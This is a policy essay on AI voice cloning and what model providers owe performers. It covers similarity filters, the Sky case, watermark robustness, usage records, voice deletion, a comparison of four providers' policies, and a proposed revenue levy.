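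ElevenLabs uses a tool called No-Go Voice to block the cloning of hundreds of public figures' voices, according to Biometric Update. This helps politicians and stars more than working narrators. Even great fame may not protect a performer if the provider doesn't care. Davis Wright Tremaine cites the case of the Indian singer Arijit Singh, the most followed artist on Spotify, whose voice the AI company Codible Ventures cloned without permission. He had to get an injunction from the Bombay High Court.

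Publicity law gives a provider some reason to block famous names, especially if it uses those names in its own advertising. Union contracts require advertisers to get consent before putting a performer's name in a prompt, but they do not require the provider to refuse the prompt.

### How similar is too similar?

A filter that checks whether two voices are too alike usually compares their speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the voices. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any score above it as a match.

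The dispute over Sky shows how hard it is to choose that threshold. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were, which means that roughly a dozen actresses were about as close or closer. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored as more similar to Sky than Johansson did.

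A threshold low enough to flag Sky as a copy of Johansson would also have flagged it as a copy of Hathaway and Russell. The researchers concluded that the voices of Sky and Johansson were "similar but likely not identical". Sky's was slightly higher and less breathy. DeepMedia, a deepfake detection company, found no evidence of a match in its own test, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024).

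False matches become more common as the list of protected performers grows. Suppose each comparison has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching two unrelated voices, and errors are independent. A new voice would have about a 26% chance of at least one false match against 300 protected performers, and about a 63% chance against 1,000. The provider could reduce the 63% to about 1% by choosing a stricter threshold that produces one false match in 100,000 comparisons, but more imitations would then get through.

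This gives providers a practical reason, besides fear of lawsuits, to protect only the most famous voices. Setting the threshold too high harms stars, because imitators can sell voices that people take for theirs. If it is too low, a working actress may be unable to license her own voice because a star happens to sound like her.

A provider could partly avoid both problems by using the score only to start a review. A reviewer could then look at the prompt, any reference recordings and how the company chose the voice. In the case of Sky, the casting records were more informative than the similarity scores. The reviewer could also test whether a voice is recognisable by playing it to listeners and asking whom they hear, without suggesting a name.

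American law partly supports this approach. Under *Midler*, it matters whether an imitation was deliberate. The NO FAKES Act would exempt coincidental likenesses of people with no public recognition. But a provider that learns of a strong resemblance to a famous performer could no longer treat it as an accident.

A Chinese case may test how the law treats AI characters whose faces resemble a performer's when the performer isn't named. Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, reports that Zhao has sued the operator of the short-drama app Hongguo and its parent company, Douyin. Viewers had posted scenes from AI-generated dramas on the app with characters who looked and sounded like her. ByteDance owns Douyin, so it faces complaints about likeness both as a platform and as a model provider.

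### Do provenance marks survive editing?

Providers' clearest legal duty is to mark the provenance of their output, which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires. California has passed a similar law for large providers, scheduled to take effect in August 2026. Seedance's output carries a visible watermark, an invisible watermark, and signed metadata that follows the C2PA standard.

An editor can crop out or cover a visible watermark. Signed metadata is a note attached to the file that records which tool made the file. Its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the note, but can't stop someone from removing it. A screen recording of the video won't contain the note, and many websites strip metadata when they compress uploads.

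An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound. In a simple version, the provider makes tiny changes throughout a recording, raising some samples and lowering others according to a secret pattern. A detector that has the pattern adds the samples that were meant to be raised and subtracts those that were meant to be lowered. The ordinary sound mostly cancels out, while the tiny changes add up.

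The signal's strength grows with the square root of the recording's length, so a clip a quarter as long gives a signal half as strong. The pattern can survive compression and moderate noise, but a four-second extract may be too short to identify. Someone can also pass marked speech through a second AI model, which re-creates the words and voice but may discard changes that listeners can't hear. ByteDance says its invisible mark should still identify videos after people share or alter them, but that doesn't establish how well the mark withstands a deliberate attempt to remove it.

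A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a performance is human. Even when the watermark survives, it shows only that AI was involved, not whose voice was used or whether that person agreed. A provider could add a code to the watermark that links the file to a consent record. A performer who found an unexpected advertisement in her voice could then ask the provider to look up the licence, and the code would not reveal her name or the customer's to the public.

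### What records does payment require?

A provider that pays by usage must record how much speech or video each replica produces. For a voice, the record must include at least the speaker's identity, the licence, the customer, the date and the length of the output. ElevenLabs must already count usage to pay the people in its Voice Library.

OpenAI needed much simpler records for Sky and the other ChatGPT voices. If an actor is paid for as long as the company uses her voice, she can check whether she is still owed money by looking for the voice in ChatGPT, without having to trust a usage count. But under those terms, she may earn the same amount whether her voice speaks for a thousand hours or ten million.

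Usage records are especially important in games with live dialogue, because the union contract bases performers' pay on the number of lines generated. If the game runs on an outside provider's model, the employer may need the provider's logs to calculate what it owes performers, so the employer should ask for them when it buys the service.

Detailed records put customers' privacy at risk. A log that lets a performer find out who made a fraudulent advertisement could also expose someone who made a lawful parody. A provider could reduce the risk by giving performers totals and keeping customers' names confidential unless a court orders disclosure.

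### Can a performer get her voice back out?

A model provider's obligations to a performer depend on where the performer's voice is stored. ElevenLabs explains that an instant clone uses the performer's recording as a reference each time it generates speech. If the company deletes the recording and any embedding made from it, the clone stops working. A professional clone involves further training, so the company must also delete the result of that training. Neither deletion changes the general speech model.

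If a developer also used a performer's recordings to train the general model, removing their influence is much harder because it is mixed with every other speaker's. The reliable method is to retrain the model without her recordings, which could cost millions of dollars for a large model. Faster methods can adjust a finished model so that it is less able to reproduce her voice, but it is difficult to show that they have removed every trace of the recordings, and they may make other voices worse.

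Retraining a model without the performer's recordings still might not give her what she wants. The retrained model can clone her voice from a short sample, because it learned from other people's recordings how voices vary. If she wants to prevent copies, the provider has to block her voice, which it can do only if she lets it store a voiceprint to recognise her by.

In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives people a qualified right to have their personal data erased, though this right is easier to apply to a stored recording than to a trained model. In the United States, a performer usually needs a contract to secure deletion. Narrativ's contract, for example, requires deletion of both her recordings and her clone. She should also ask for a fixed deadline for answering complaints. If OpenAI had promised to answer within 48 hours instead of "expeditiously", Cranston and others could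 have shown when it was late.

### What four developers promise

Providers' published policies differ partly because their products differ. For its custom voice cloud service, Google asks speakers to record a set consent statement and approves customers before they can use the service. It also adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the output of many of its models. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS with open weights, so anyone can download and run the trained model. The model's standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, does not require users to get a speaker's consent.

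| | OpenAI | Google | ElevenLabs | Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a copy | Opt-in for Sora 2, now discontinued | Recorded statement for custom voices | Live check for professional clones; a ticked box for others in early 2025 | Not required by the licence |
| Famous people | No deliberate imitation of a celebrity's distinctive voice | No deceptive impersonation | Hundreds of public figures' voices blocked | No block that a user couldn't remove |
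| Payment | Continuing pay for ChatGPT's voice actors; unspecified for Sora | Negotiated with the actors it hires | By usage in the Voice Library | None |
| Withdrawal | A prompt response to complaints about Sora | Depends on the product | Up to two years' notice | Downloaded copies remain in use |

ElevenLabs has the most developed system for paying people whose voices it copies, because it sells access to those voices. OpenAI offered better security to the actors it chose for ChatGPT's voices, but it chose only five. None of the four providers promises anything to a performer who loses work to an invented voice.

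### What if the output resembles nobody?

Suppose a publisher that would normally pay a narrator $3,000 for an audiobook generates it in an invented voice instead. The voice resembles nobody, the file is correctly labelled, and everyone whose recordings trained the model agreed and was paid. The narrator has lost $3,000, but she has no obvious claim against the company that made the model.

People who say that a model provider owes performers something often argue both that performers' recordings made the model possible and that the model takes their jobs. These arguments favour different people. If a provider bought all its training recordings from 1,000 retired actors at a fair price, it has paid them what it owes, but the working narrators its model displaces have received nothing. If a provider took the recordings without asking, it owes something to the people recorded even if none of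 them loses a job.

The argument that model providers owe performers for lost jobs is hard to limit to AI. Tractor makers don't compensate farm workers, and sellers of home studio equipment don't compensate recording engineers. Societies usually help displaced workers through taxes, benefits and retraining, if at all. But generative models, unlike tractors, learn the work from recordings of the people they replace. Providers also advertise the replacement. ElevenLabs tells game developers they can cast characters "without booking a single studio session".

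#### The case for a levy

A levy could roughly answer both arguments without tracing outputs to particular performers. Providers would pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund, as advertisers already pay into SAG-AFTRA's benefit plans when they use synthetic performers. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a similar levy for authors in 2023, with collecting societies distributing the money.

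The United States has a precedent for charging the makers of a technology. Since 1992, companies that make or import certain digital audio recorders have owed 2% of the price, and companies that make blank media for them have owed 3%. The money goes to music rights holders because nobody could track what people copied at home. Session musicians and singers share only 4% of the fund for recordings, so performers would need to negotiate how the money is divided as well as the rate.

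The sums might also disappoint performers. A 2% levy on ElevenLabs' reported revenue of $600 million would raise $12 million. Split equally among 160,000 performers, roughly SAG-AFTRA's membership, that would be $75 each. Split among 2,000 people who had lost substantial work, it would be $6,000 each, but the fund would have to identify them, and the evidence on lost earnings is too poor for that. Paying the money into health plans would avoid having to identify them, but many of the performers who need help most aren't covered by those plans.

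Legislators would also have to decide which revenue to count. A company may use the same invented voice for an audiobook, a bus announcement and a phone system that no actor would have recorded. A levy on all of these uses would charge for work that performers never had. Limiting it to audiobooks, advertising, games and film would be fairer, but customers would have to declare what they were making.

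#### The case that the user should pay

A user such as a publisher knows whether it had a budget for a narrator, while the provider sees only text and a request for a voice. The commercials contract likewise charges the advertiser, who decides whether to hire an actor. If the provider had to pay too, two payments could be due for the same synthetic performer.

Payment through union contracts works well for large advertisers that have signed them, but badly for thousands of small customers whom no union can find or bargain with. One provider may serve them all, and charging it a levy would be much cheaper than charging each of them. A reasonable compromise would be to let customers deduct from the levy whatever they already pay under a union contract. Advertisers who had negotiated with performers would then pay only once, and other professional users would no longer save money by avoiding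 the union.

The provider's share of responsibility is easier to justify for traceable harms. A user may lie about having permission, but only the provider can require a live check before the clone exists. Users also can't inspect the training data or add a reliable watermark afterward.

#### The open-weight objection

Neither a levy nor a well-run complaint desk works when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. The developer receives no payment, keeps no usage records and can't withdraw a voice from copies it doesn't control. A user who can edit the software can usually switch off its filters and watermarking. If strict rules made commercial services expensive or inconvenient, some customers would move to open models, and performers would lose the work and the levy.

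That limits how high a levy can be, but it doesn't excuse a commercial service from checking consent. Customers are unlikely to set up their own speech model to avoid reading one sentence aloud or paying an extra 2%. Developers of open models can also act before they publish. They can train on licensed recordings, and they can release a model with a few preset voices while withholding the component that copies new ones. Other people might build a replacement, but casual users would find copying harder.

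Large developers often also sell hosted access to their open models, and a levy could cover that income. To cover private use, legislators would have to put a levy on hardware, as they did with digital recorders. But most people who buy a powerful graphics card want it for games or other work, so they would pay the levy without generating any voices.
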